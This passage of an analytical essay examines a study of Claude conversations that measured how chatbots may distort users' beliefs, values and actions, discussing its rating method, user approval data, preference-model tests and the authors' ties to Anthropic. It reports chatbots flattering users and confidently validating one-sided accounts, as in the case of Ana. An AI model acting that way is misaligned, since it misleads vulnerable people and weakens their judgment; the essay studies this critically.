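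Satisfaction isn't evidence of a problem either. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. People most often said that chatbots had made them better able to shape their own lives. One linked her use of AI to leaving an unfaithful boyfriend, and another said it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a cult.

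The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains, but in the Claude conversations the potential for distortion was highest among the most vulnerable users. Both findings may be right, since people in trouble with nobody else to ask have the most to gain from good advice and are the least protected from bad advice. Beacock and colleagues, several of whom work for Google, which also develops chatbots, warn that feeling more capable may not lead to lasting capability.

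### Whether every false belief should count

The definition treats any inaccurate belief as disempowering, whereas even Pugh thinks only some false beliefs reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues grant that someone can be highly authentic while badly misinformed, so they treat accuracy as a separate part of empowerment. This is a reasonable way to use the word, but it means their rates don't measure how often people lost autonomy. If the chatbot didn't correct a mistaken divorce statistic, that could count as mild reality distortion potential even if the statistic didn't affect what Ana did.

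The rater often can't identify which beliefs are false, because it has only the one-sided account that the chatbot had. That account doesn't establish whether Ana's partner is manipulating her. The rater is instructed to look for unwarranted confidence about things like another person's motives, so a confident yes to Ana would get the same rating whether or not her partner was manipulating her. The rating is therefore a poor measure of false belief, but a fairly good measure of the problem in Ana's case, where the chatbot agreed with her twice and her confidence rose further than the evidence warranted.

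### What users approve of

Sharma and colleagues found the above-average approval mentioned earlier in 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80% of the ratings were positive, and the share was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential of each kind.

The share was also above average for actualized reality distortion, but well below it for actualized distortion of values or actions. The low ratings are almost guaranteed, because a conversation is counted in those two categories only if the user expresses regret or something like it. The high ratings for reality distortion are more informative, because they suggest that most people who adopted an unfounded belief didn't realise it was unfounded. In the main sample, too, most such users kept the belief. The ratings don't show whether the same people would have preferred a more careful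 answer.

Over the same period, moderate or severe potential became more common in the rated conversations, especially after May 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was gradual. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have sent less feedback about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make other problems look more common.

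Ratings matter more if developers train models on them. Many developers use a preference model, a program that scores replies by how much people would probably like them. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's on 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The replies that the preference model scored highest were disempowering about as often as replies picked at random, so it did little to encourage or prevent them.

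Some of the replies the researchers counted as disempowering seem harmless. In one conversation, a tired user with a report due at five hasn't eaten and asks the chatbot to "just decide for me". One reply orders her to eat immediately and then work for 45 minutes. The other gives much the same advice but adds that she knows her body and her work better. The preference model scored the first at 0.84 and the second at −0.14, and the researchers present this as a case of the model preferring disempowerment. But it is hard to see how advice to eat and then work put her deeper values at risk. The researchers admit that their grader sometimes rated identical advice differently only because one version added something like "but you know best".

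### A company studying its own product

Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic and two at the University of Toronto. Outsiders can't check the sample, because only Anthropic has the conversations. Claude models wrote both the replies and the ratings. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of flattery when writing, it may also overlook it when rating, which would make the problem look rarer than it is. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) says more generally that there is reason to doubt what companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about how people use their models.

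On the other hand, the results are unflattering to Anthropic, and the researchers published their rating instructions so that others could use them. The International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading conference, included *Who's in Charge?* in its 2026 programme. Mrinank Sharma, who led the project, has since resigned from the company. According to NDTV's *What Mrinak Sharma Was Working On Before Quitting Anthropic*, his resignation letter described the project as an effort to understand how AI could "distort our humanity". This is some reason to think he wasn't trying to play the problem down, though it doesn't make the numbers more accurate.

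No outside team seems to have repeated the study yet. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) matches the aims of a course on using AI to the study's categories, but its author made the match after reading the study and acknowledges the risk of seeing a fit that isn't there.

Others could apply the published instructions to WildChat, a public collection of 1,039,785 ChatGPT conversations, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026). These date from April 2023 to May 2024, so they would show how much older models distorted people's judgment. They would also share one of the original study's problems. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses the same collection, notes that people who seem to accept an answer may have checked it somewhere else. If Ana thanked the chatbot for its verdict and then phoned a friend who knew them both, the transcript would include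 her thanks but not the call.
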